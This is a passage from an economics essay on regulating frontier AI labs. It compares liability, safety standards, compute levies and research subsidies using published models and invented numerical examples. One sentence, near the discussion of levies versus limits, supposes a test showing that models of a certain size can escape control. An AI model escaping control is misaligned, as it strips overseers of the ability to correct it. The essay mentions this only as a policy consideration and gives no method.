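With both instruments, each firm takes whichever level of care is higher, the standard or the level that liability makes worthwhile. Shavell illustrates this with firms whose possible harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The best standard without liability is $86.12 of care per firm. With liability, it depends on how much of the harm firms expect to pay for:

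| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better instrument on its own | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

For the firms with $80,000, the standard can be as low as $70 because it affects only those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. Liability already makes the others spend more. If the regulator lowered the standard without liability, every firm would cut back, including the most dangerous ones. For the firms with $60,000, liability is so weak that no firm spends more than $86.12 because of it. Liability then adds nothing, and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

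Large labs could be in either position, depending on the harm, so a single low standard for all harms would be a mistake. For an accident like the breach of Hugging Face, a rich lab can pay the damages, and the case for using both instruments is good. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion catastrophe, an $800 billion firm bears at most 16 percent of the loss, even if victims are certain to sue. If that share is too small to make the most dangerous lab do more than the standard requires, the standard for such harms should be as strict as it would be without liability.

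Shavell also considers a version of the example in which the regulator knows whether an accident at any firm would do an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm, while the firms, which don't know, expect $10,000. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 percent chance of a suit, the best standard is $81 when the extra harm is $20,000 and $70 when it is $10,000. When it is zero, there should be no standard, because firms that overestimate the danger already take enough care. In AI, an intelligence agency might know more than a lab about who is trying to steal the lab's models, while the lab knows more about what the models can do.

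The model has only one market failure, and two instruments help because each corrects some of the other's errors. Firms in the model choose how careful to be, but not how much of the activity to carry out, and they don't produce knowledge that others can use. Shavell's result therefore supports combining liability with safety duties but has no bearing on research subsidies.

### A minimum standard when courts are unpredictable

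Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, firms can always pay damages and victims always sue, but liability depends on negligence, and nobody knows in advance how much care a court will demand.

When a firm is unsure what standard of care a court will apply, extra care saves it money in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, which the firm counts only to the extent that it expects to lose in court. It also makes losing less likely, and this saving can be much larger than the benefit to society. Firms take too much care if they can guess the court's standard fairly accurately, because a little more care then makes them much safer from liability. They take too little if the standard is so uncertain that a little more care hardly changes their chances, if they expect courts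 to be lenient, or if extra care is expensive.

In a hypothetical example, a lab can spend up to $3 million on isolating a test. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a court would require it to spend nothing, a 20 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $2 million and a 20 percent chance of $3 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on isolation | Expected harm | Cost to society | Lab's expected cost, no minimum | Lab's expected cost, minimum of 1 | Lab's expected cost, minimum of 2 |
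|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.50 | Illegal | Illegal |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | **2.05** | 3.10 | Illegal |
| 2 | 2.0 | **4.0** | 2.40 | **2.80** | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |

Society would be best off if the lab spent $2 million, but without regulation it spends $1 million. Suppose the government requires at least $1 million. The lab already spends that much, yet it raises its spending to $2 million. It reasons that no court will now accept less than $1 million, so it gives more weight to stricter standards, and its estimate of the chance that a court would demand more than $1 million rises from 30 to 60 percent. If the government instead requires the ideal $2 million, the lab spends $3 million, which is too much.

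This is why Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a standard used alongside negligence should be set below the ideal level of care. They also show that adding a standard makes things worse if firms are already too careful, because it makes them more careful still. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find a gap in the proof, which doesn't allow for the possibility that courts may find firms liable more often when the harm is greatest. They close it with mild extra assumptions, for example that courts base damages on the harm a firm should have expected instead of the harm that occurred.

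The result depends more heavily on how a lab revises its expectations. In the example, the lab might think that a court that would have required nothing will now require only the legal minimum. With a minimum of $1 million, the chance that a court demands more stays at 30 percent, so the lab keeps spending $1 million. In that case, the government should set the minimum at the ideal level of $2 million, and the argument for a laxer standard no longer holds.

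Kolstad and colleagues expect standards of care to be especially uncertain for new technologies, and give genetic engineering as an example. Frontier AI fits this description. Courts may also be lenient if they compare a lab with the rest of its industry. Both points suggest that labs facing negligence liability would take too little care, so a minimum standard would probably help. This argument doesn't apply under strict liability, because a court doesn't have to decide how much care was enough.

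### A carbon tax with a research subsidy

Climate economics provides the best-known case for combining a broad instrument with a research subsidy. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues model an economy that can produce goods with clean or dirty technology. Scientists choose which of the two to improve, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Dirty technology starts out ahead and has the larger market, so research on it pays better. Its lead therefore grows, and without government action the environment eventually collapses.

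A carbon tax reduces pollution now and makes dirty research less profitable, so a high enough tax could redirect scientists to clean research on its own. But it would have to be higher than current pollution justifies, and people would give up more consumption than necessary while clean technology caught up. A research subsidy redirects scientists directly, which lets the government set the tax mainly according to the damage from pollution. In the model, patent holders also charge too much for their machines. Correcting this third market failure takes a third instrument, a subsidy for using the machines, which matches Tinbergen's count.

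Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that relying on the tax alone, rather than the best combination of tax and subsidy, is equivalent to people losing between 1.02 and 3.15 percent of their consumption in every period. The range covers two discount rates and two assumptions about how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy. In one case, the initial tax has to be 40 times as high as it would be with a subsidy.

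These figures also help in deciding whether to adopt one instrument now or wait until both are possible. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, using only the tax costs between 1.0 and 1.9 percent of consumption, while doing nothing for ten years and then adopting the best policy costs between 2.3 and 8.5 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, waiting costs less, at most 0.7 percent compared with at least 1.7 percent for the tax alone.

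The main mechanism has good support. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion) uses car industry patents from 80 countries and finds that companies facing higher fuel prices develop more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tend to continue the kind of research they have done before. The size of the effects is more doubtful. *The environment and directed technical change* (Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne, 2011) argues that the model's numbers don't support its optimistic conclusions about ambitious climate policy.

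### Where the climate comparison fails

Most safety research makes frontier systems less dangerous rather than replacing them, so it is closer to a filter on a coal plant's chimney than to a wind farm. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this kind of research in a variant of their model, in which scientists improve either the productivity of machines or their cleanliness. A subsidy can still prevent disaster, and it still belongs alongside a tax if knowledge spills over or patents expire. But it slows growth, because it takes scientists away from making machines more productive. It also has to be permanent, whereas in the main model the government can end the subsidy once clean technology has taken the lead. A government that subsidised AI safety research should therefore not count on being able to end the subsidy.

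A carbon tax makes coal more expensive, which helps whoever invents a better solar panel. A compute levy doesn't create a similar market for safety methods, because it falls equally on safe and dangerous systems. Even a levy 40 times higher would not replace the subsidy. Liability works more like the carbon tax, because a method that prevents harm saves the lab from paying damages.

Safety experiments use compute too, so a levy on compute makes them more expensive. The government could exempt them, but that would encourage developers to label other work as safety research. Climate policy largely avoids this problem because designing solar panels requires burning little coal.

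The comparison does hold in one respect. A tax is an expensive way to correct a shortage of research, because it has to restrict the whole activity to make up for the missing knowledge.

### A model with four labs

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers and describes no real lab. Four identical labs each choose how much compute to use, *q*, and how much safety research to do. Their research adds up to *X*, and every lab can use all of it. Each lab gains 2.5*q* − *q*²/2 from its compute, so extra compute is worth less the more it already has. Each lab also does harm of *kq*/*Y* to others, where *k* is 2 and *Y* is 1 + *X*. Compared with no research, one unit therefore halves the harm from every lab's compute, and three units cut it to a quarter. A unit of research costs 1, measured in the same money as the gains and harm, say billions of dollars. The net benefit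 to society is the labs' gains minus the harm and the cost of research.

With no policy, each lab uses compute until another unit is worth nothing to it, which happens at 2.5 units. It does no research, since research protects only other people. The four labs gain 12.5 and cause harm of 20.

| Policy | Compute per lab | Total research | Labs' gain | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
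| None | 2.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 20 | −7.5 |
| Best levy alone (2 per unit) | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Full strict liability alone | 1.22 | 0.56 | 9.22 | 6.25 | 2.41 |
| Best public research alone | 2.5 | 3.47 | 12.5 | 4.47 | 4.56 |
| Full strict liability and a 75% subsidy | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Levy of 0.5 and public research | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 5.0 |

The labs' gains in the table leave out levies, damages and subsidies, because these only move money from one party to another.

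To find the best combination, suppose each lab bears a share *b* of the harm it causes, pays a levy of *t* per unit of compute, and gets back a share *s* of its research spending. The lab adds compute until the value of another unit equals what it costs the lab:

2.5 − *q* = *bk*/*Y* + *t*

It adds research until its part of the cost equals the damages that another unit would save it:

1 − *s* = *bkq*/*Y*²

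Society's conditions are different. Compute should cover all the harm it does, and another unit of research reduces the harm from all four labs:

2.5 − *q* = *k*/*Y*

1 = 4*kq*/*Y*²

The labs' choices match society's if the levy is *t* = (1 − *b*)*k*/*Y* and the subsidy is *s* = 1 − *b*/4. The levy covers the harm that liability leaves out, and the subsidy covers the value of research to everyone except the lab that pays for it.

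Putting *k* = 2 into society's two conditions gives *Y*³ − 20*Y* + 16 = 0. The only solution of at least 1 is *Y* = 4, so total research should be 3 and each lab should use 2 units of compute. With full liability, *b* is 1, so the levy is zero and the subsidy is 75 percent. With no liability, the levy is 0.5 and the subsidy is 100 percent, which amounts to public research. If labs bear half the harm, the levy is 0.25 and the subsidy is 87.5 percent.

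Liability alone leads to too little research because each lab counts only a quarter of what its research is worth. With *b* = 1 and no subsidy, the labs' conditions give *Y* = 1.56, so they do less than a fifth of the ideal amount of research. They then limit their compute because their systems are still dangerous. The subsidy raises both research and compute.

The levy alone does badly for a related reason. Without research, each unit of compute causes 2 units of harm, and the levy has to be four times as high as in the best combination. It cuts total harm to 4 units, but only by shrinking the industry by 80 percent. The best combination also leaves 4 units of harm but allows four times as much compute, so society gets more from AI for the same harm.

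In this model, a subsidy to the labs has no effect on its own unless it covers the whole cost of safety research. A lab that pays for none of the harm it causes gains nothing from the research, so it won't pay any of the cost. Real labs have some commercial reasons to make their products safer, so they would respond to a partial subsidy. But the subsidy would achieve more if the labs also expected to pay for accidents.

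Combining liability with a subsidy gives the same result as combining a levy with public research only because the model leaves out the care labs take. If labs could also spend money on isolating their own tests, liability would reward them for it, but the levy would not. The levy would then need another instrument, such as a minimum safety standard.

### Choosing the rate of subsidy

With full liability and research that every lab can use, the subsidy should be 1 − 1/*n* for *n* labs, or 50 percent for two labs, 67 percent for three and 90 percent for ten. It is zero for a single lab, because that lab receives the whole benefit of its research in lower damages. Several labs could get the same result by funding research jointly, if antitrust law allowed it and none dropped out to use the results for free.

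In the earlier example, a grant of just over $4 million was enough for a $10 million project that would help three labs equally. A 67 percent subsidy would pay $6.7 million for the same project, but the government wouldn't need to know how much each project would save. With the subsidy, a lab pays a third of the cost and receives a third of the benefit, so it accepts every project whose total benefit exceeds its cost and turns down the rest.

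If rivals can use only part of the research, the subsidy rate should be lower. When each rival gets a fraction *f* of the benefit, the rate is 1 − 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*f*). With four labs and *f* equal to one half, the rate is 60 percent.

The 25 percent credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed looks low by this measure. With four labs and full liability, 25 percent is the right rate only if each rival gets a ninth of the benefit. In the four-lab model, where each rival gets the full benefit, adding a 25 percent subsidy to full liability raises total research from 0.56 to 1 and the net benefit from 2.4 to 3.5. That helps, but it is less than half the improvement a 75 percent subsidy would bring. If labs bear only half the harm they cause, the rate should be at least 50 percent even with no spillover. Labs that make money from safer products need a smaller subsidy, since they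 have another reason to do the research.

These rates apply to the full cost of research to a lab, which may be more than it pays for the chips. In the earlier example of a lab that can't buy more chips, an hour of computing had a price of $2 but was worth $6 to the lab in capability research and $4 in safety research. If the $4 is damages the lab avoids and three rivals benefit equally, the hour of safety research is worth $16 to society. But the lab needs a subsidy of more than $2 to switch to safety research, and a 75 percent credit on the price pays only $1.50. A credit of 75 percent on the $6 the lab gives up would pay $4.50, which is enough. Tax officials can't observe that $6, so when chips are scarce, a required safety share or public computing time for outside researchers may work better than a credit.

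### Paying for research with a levy

In the four-lab model, a levy of 0.5 per unit on 8 units of compute raises 4, which covers the research cost of 3 and leaves 1. Faivre and Cen suggest spending a levy's revenue on oversight, and at least on these numbers, that suggestion could extend to research.

The surplus depends on the formula for harm. When harm is *kq*/*Y*, the best levy always raises exactly 1 more than the best amount of research costs. If research reduced harm faster, so that harm was *kq*/*Y*², the best levy would raise about 1.7 and the best amount of research would cost about 2.3. The levy would no longer cover the research, because more effective research leaves less harm to tax.

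A government should set the levy according to the harm and the research budget according to what the research achieves, and cover any gap from general taxes. If it requires the two to match, it may set the levy too high in order to fund research, or spend money on poor projects just because the levy raised it. Research takes years to make systems safer, so the right levy starts high and falls as the research succeeds. A research institute that depended on the levy could then lose its income because its work had succeeded.

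Liability raises no money for the government. With full liability and a 75 percent subsidy, the labs pay 4 in damages to their victims, and taxpayers pay 2.25 for the subsidy. With the levy, the government can pay for the research, but the victims get nothing unless it compensates them separately. If labs bear half the harm, the levy of 0.25 raises 2, the subsidy costs 2.6, and victims recover half of their losses.

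### When a second instrument adds nothing or does damage

Two instruments can charge a lab twice for the same harm. Suppose the government funds 3 units of research and charges a levy of 0.5 per unit of compute, while the courts make labs pay for all the harm they cause. Each unit of compute does 0.5 of harm, but the lab now pays 1 in levy and damages. The labs cut their compute from 2 to 1.5, and the net benefit falls from 5.0 to 4.5. This is slightly worse than funding research and charging the labs nothing.

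The levy should therefore cover only the harm that courts won't make labs pay for, such as the part of a catastrophe that exceeds a lab's assets. Alternatively, a lab could deduct the levy from any damages it owes, though the government would then have to make up the difference to victims. Such adjustments are difficult because, as Shavell points out, a government has to set a tax before anyone knows how much harm will occur, whereas a court sets damages afterwards. An official choosing the levy therefore has to predict how much the courts will make labs pay.

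A research programme adds nothing if research is too expensive. If a unit of research cost 5 instead of 1 in the four-lab model, the best policy would be the levy alone, with a net benefit of 0.5. Buying one unit of research and adjusting the levy to match would reduce the net benefit to −0.5. A 75 percent subsidy to fully liable labs would do no harm here, because research would not be worth even a quarter of its price to them and they would never claim the money. Subsidising labs therefore has an advantage over a fixed public budget, which officials may spend whether or not the projects are good.

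Legislators can also undo the benefit of using two instruments by making compliance with a standard a full defence in court. In Shavell's example, a $70 standard is enough because liability makes the more dangerous firms spend more. If meeting the standard protected them from lawsuits, every firm would spend only $70. The regulator would have to raise the standard to $86.12, and liability would add nothing. Shavell notes that the law generally doesn't treat compliance as immunity. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find another reason to keep the standard below what courts demand. Damages often can't fully compensate a victim, for example after a death. In their model, regulation then allows courts to apply a higher and more efficient standard of negligence.

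A compliance defence can still make sense if the legal minimum is already at the ideal level. In the isolation example, a minimum of $2 million led the lab to spend $3 million because it feared a court would be even stricter. With a compliance defence, it would spend $2 million, which is best for society. But if the minimum were $1 million, the lab would spend only $1 million with the defence. A legislature can therefore set a low minimum without a defence or an ideal minimum with one. It should avoid combining a low minimum with a defence, though labs have a strong incentive to lobby for that.

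Each instrument also costs money to run. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts administrative cost among the four main factors in choosing between liability and regulation, along with who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay and whether victims will sue. Liability has an advantage here because courts get involved only after someone is harmed, while inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most industries, because there are few labs to inspect and one lawsuit over a complicated accident could cost more than years of inspections.

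Whether a second instrument is worth its cost depends on which one is already in place. In the four-lab model, adding a 75 percent subsidy to full liability raises the net benefit by 2.6, while adding a levy to public research raises it by 0.4. If each addition cost 1 a year to run, adding the subsidy would be worthwhile, even after paying auditors to catch relabelled research, but adding the levy would not.

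## Setting the instruments when the risk cannot be priced

The four-lab model gave exact answers because it set the harm from compute, *k*, at 2. No government has such a figure for frontier AI, and the existing estimates it could use differ by a factor of ten or more.

### What a correct price would need

To set a levy equal to the harm from one more unit of compute, a government has to know how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm it would do, and how much one more unit changes either. If a large training run raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000, the levy on that run should be $100 million. The levy should be $10 million if the true figure is one in a million, and $1 billion if it is one in 10,000.

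The effect of one more unit is the hardest to estimate, and it can't be calculated from the total risk alone. Suppose everyone agrees on a 5 percent chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $500 billion. If the risk is proportional to compute and the labs use 1,000 units, the levy should be $500 million a unit. But if the danger comes from a training method that works just as well with half the compute, using less compute hardly reduces the risk, and the right levy is close to zero. A research subsidy has the same problem, since its value depends on how much another million dollars of research would reduce the risk.

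Some harms may not suit a price at all. Faivre and Cen give privacy loss and discrimination as examples, because they violate people's rights.

### How far experts disagree

Surveys show that researchers disagree widely about total risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, covering more than 2,500 researchers with papers in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. The respondents answered before the systems and incidents of 2025 and 2026, so their views may have changed.

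The gap between the median and the mean matters because expected harm depends on the mean. If nine researchers put the risk at 2 percent and a tenth puts it at 80 percent, the median is 2 percent but the mean is 9.8 percent. A government that trusted all ten equally should plan for 9.8 percent, although nine of them would call that far too high. The levy would depend mostly on how much the government trusted the tenth researcher.

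Deferring to eminent researchers doesn't settle how serious the risk is, because they disagree. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who consider such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

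### How much spending the risk would justify

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend each year to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

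American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). This figure counts only people alive today, but it is what they would pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it.

In Jones's model, the risk arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If society spends *x*, the chance of extinction is

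δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Society should spend until the value of the lives that another dollar would save no longer exceeds the value of consuming that dollar.

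If *s* is the share of GDP that society spends, this condition becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With what Jones considers a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend nearly 1.8 percent of GDP. Solving the full model with the baseline values gives spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

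The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
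| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Higher risk always justifies more spending on safety, but higher effectiveness justifies more only up to a point. Spending a lot isn't worthwhile if it barely reduces risk, and society needs to spend less if the money reduces risk very effectively.

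Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. Spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Roughly, this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. A risk of 0.1 percent would also bring the product below 1.

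The case for spending therefore depends as much on whether safety research works as on how dangerous AI is. Raising the top of the range for the initial risk from 2 to 10 percent increases the average best budget to 20.7 percent of GDP, but the best budget is still zero in 12.8 percent of simulations. Valuing one future generation as large as today's population has a similar effect: the average is 18.4 percent of GDP, and the best budget is zero in 15 percent of simulations.

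The calculation is evidence that present spending is too low, since most combinations of inputs justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP, far more than programmes such as the £27 million Alignment Project. But none of these figures is a sensible research budget for next year. 15.8 percent of US GDP is more than $4 trillion, and there are not nearly enough safety researchers to spend that well. Jones also chose the range for effectiveness without measurements of what safety spending achieves, and leaves open whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

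### A levy or a limit

A government that can't set an exact price could limit the amount of compute instead. If it knows what compute is worth to the labs, a levy and a limit can have the same effect. In the four-lab model, a levy of 0.5 and a limit of 2 units per lab lead to the same amount of compute. Misjudging only the harm doesn't change this, because the labs respond to the levy or the limit, not to harm they don't pay for.

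The choice between a levy and a limit on compute matters when the government is also unsure what compute is worth to the labs. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis, limits work better when firms' marginal costs are fairly flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity. For a compute levy, the relevant cost is what a lab gives up by using one less unit of compute. The government has to compare how quickly this cost changes to how quickly the harm from each extra unit rises.

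In a hypothetical example, labs already using *Q* units of compute gain either 22 − *Q* or 18 − *Q* million dollars per extra unit, with equal probability. The labs know which, but the government doesn't. The harm from each extra unit might be flat, at $15 million, or steep, at 3*Q* million dollars. In both cases, a government that goes by the average gain would aim for 5 units, using either a levy of $15 million a unit or a limit of 5 units.

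| Policy | Compute if labs value it highly | Compute if they value it less | Average loss if harm is flat | Average loss if harm is steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Limit of 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Levy of 13.5 and limit of 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0 |

Losses are in millions of dollars, compared with the best the government could do if it knew what the labs know. When harm is flat, the levy is right, since any use of compute worth more than $15 million a unit should go ahead. When harm is steep, the levy lets eager labs use 7 units, although the seventh does about $21 million of harm and is worth only $15 million. The limit prevents this. A somewhat lower levy with a limit above it does better than the limit alone in both cases, but the combination's zero loss for steep harm depends on compute having only two possible values.

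Catastrophic harm from AI could be small up to some level of capability and enormous beyond it. A limit suits such a risk only if the government knows roughly where that level is. Suppose crossing it does $40 million of harm, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8 units. Each unit in that range then adds the same $10 million of expected harm, which favours a levy. Evidence that narrows the range, such as a test showing that models of a certain size can escape control, would strengthen the case for a limit.

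### When labs are more optimistic than regulators

In Weitzman's model, firms know something the regulator doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues instead consider labs that disagree with the regulator about the danger, and assume the labs are more optimistic. Suppose releasing a model would earn a lab $50 million. The regulator expects the release to do $80 million of harm to outsiders, and the lab expects $30 million. If the lab has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects a profit of $20 million and goes ahead. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $30 million. An $80 million levy charged before the release would stop it, whatever the lab believed about the harm.

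But a levy works less well when the lab can first try the model on a limited number of users. Testing on more users makes it more likely that the lab will find any danger, but it also increases the harm done during the test. An optimistic lab underestimates that harm and expects good results, so it tests on too many people. The levy that would correct this depends on how optimistic the lab is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, point out that labs would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less, so the regulator would have to set one levy for labs with very different beliefs.

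Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a two-stage rule. The regulator decides whether a lab can release an AI model straight to the public or must first test it on a capped number of users. After the test, the regulator approves the model or orders its withdrawal. In their theoretical analysis, the regulator doesn't need to know what labs believe, because every lab wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator allows. The rule also works when a lab can't pay for all the harm it might do. Their example of a limited test is Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

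The result depends on the regulator's estimate being right. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule blocks useful models, whereas a levy would let a confident lab pay and proceed. The result also requires tests to be much safer than full release, but the breach of Hugging Face began in a test. A trial period doesn't help if the lab can't withdraw the model afterwards, as when it publishes the model for anyone to download. In the version of the analysis where release is irreversible, the regulator just permits or forbids it.

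Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making labs pay for harm afterwards works well when labs know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce damages.

### Waiting to learn, or learning by use

If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, a government could slow its spread until more evidence comes in. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it is harmful, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever come.

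A sector should switch to the technology when its gain this year exceeds the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that it can't switch back, times the lasting loss if it can't. A sector that can always switch back therefore has no reason to wait. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster would take ten years on average to appear, so the chance of one in the first year is about 1 percent. Suppose also that a sector would gain $10 million a year from switching, but if a disaster happened, it would have a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back and losing $3 billion. Its expected loss in the first year is $15 million, so it should wait. After a little over four years without a disaster, the expected loss falls below $10 million and the sector should switch.

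Adoption should therefore be gradual. Under fairly weak conditions, it should start slowly and speed up only when people are reasonably sure that no disaster is coming. Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities. A more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so the loss from a short delay is comparatively small.

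In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this completely. If the government can't tailor taxes this way, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can still help. A single levy on all compute can't vary by sector.

This argument for waiting depends on society learning about the danger just as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that problems show up only when people use the technology. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from the Gan who models racing labs.) Sam Altman has similarly said that the only appropriate way to deal with the risks is "to ship product and learn".

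Suppose AI would bring $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods if everyone used it, but there is a 20 percent chance that it would also do $5 billion of harm in each. The expected net benefit in the first period is therefore zero. If society can reverse its decision, it should still adopt AI fully at once, because it will then know for certain whether AI is harmful before the second period. There is an 80 percent chance that AI is safe and society can keep using it, so this plan has an expected value of $800 million. If adoption is irreversible, the best plan is to begin with half adoption, which might reveal the danger while the commitment is still limited. This plan has an expected value of only $200 million.

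Gans's case for speed is convincing for harms such as bad advice from a chatbot, which appear in ordinary use and which a lab can fix. It is weaker for a catastrophe that leaves no later period in which to apply what was learned. The case also depends on how much labs can learn in private. If isolated tests reveal a danger as reliably as public use does, labs don't need to expose the public to the danger to discover it.

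### Liability or restrictions in advance

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares liability with bans and taxes when there are two competing technologies and either may prove harmful. The ideal policy is a tax on each equal to its expected harm. But a government may find it politically difficult to tax a technology before anyone has shown that it is harmful. If it taxes only proven harm, firms move towards the untested alternative, which could also be dangerous. Liability discourages this because a firm using the untested technology knows it will have to pay if harm appears.

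If the government taxes one way of building models after that method causes an accident, labs have a reason to switch to a method that nobody has studied. Gans finds that a ban on research does worse than a ban on use, because under a research ban firms can keep using the harmful technology they already have. A tax on proven harm does at least as well as a ban on use, partly because it leaves room to improve the harmful technology until its benefits exceed its harm.

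He concludes that in many situations liability does better than restrictions imposed in advance. But harm in his model can be at most twice the gain from one successful round of research, so his ranking has little bearing on catastrophes. The firms in his model also share the regulator's view of the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion because the labs in their model disagree with the regulator about the risks, which seems closer to the situation in frontier AI.

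### The four-lab model with the wrong harm

The four-lab model can show how much a mistaken estimate reduces the net benefit to society. Suppose the government sets each policy for *k* = 2, but the true value is half or twice that. The table gives the resulting net benefit.

| Policy | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | −7.5 | −27.5 |
| Levy of 2 alone | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
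| Public research alone | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Levy of 0.5 and public research | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Full liability and a 75% subsidy, if labs know *k* and can pay | 7.4 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Best possible | 7.4 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The levy with public research comes fairly close to the best possible result in each case, while the levy alone does badly even when the estimate is right. If *k* is 1, the levy alone is no better than doing nothing, because the benefits it destroys are as large as the harm it prevents. Adding the small levy to public research makes little difference when *k* is 1 but adds 0.9 when *k* is 4, so it protects against having underestimated the harm.

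Liability with a subsidy reaches the best result even if the government doesn't know *k*, because the labs adjust their own compute and research to the true harm. Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014), in *It's All in the Mix!*, find something similar for polluting firms whose cleaner technology also helps their rivals. In their model, either strict liability or negligence, combined with a suitable research subsidy, can produce the best outcome if everyone has complete information.

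Labs don't have complete information, and they are least likely to be able to pay when *k* is large. If *k* is 4 but they can pay for only half the harm, they act as if it were 2. The net benefit is then 1.0, the same as with the levy and public research. If they can pay for only a quarter of the harm, the net benefit falls to −1.4. It would also be −1.4 if labs could pay in full but optimistically believed *k* was 1.

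### Policies that tolerate a wrong estimate

A government has to estimate *k*, but it can choose policies that depend less on the estimate. When the government also funds the right amount of research, the best levy is 0.34 if *k* is 1, 0.5 if it is 2 and 0.76 if it is 4. The levy only a little more than doubles when the harm quadruples, because more research makes each unit of compute less dangerous. Without research, the levy would have to rise from 1 to at least 2.5, a level that would shut the industry down. Uncertainty about *k* is therefore a reason to prefer a moderate levy alongside research to a high levy alone.

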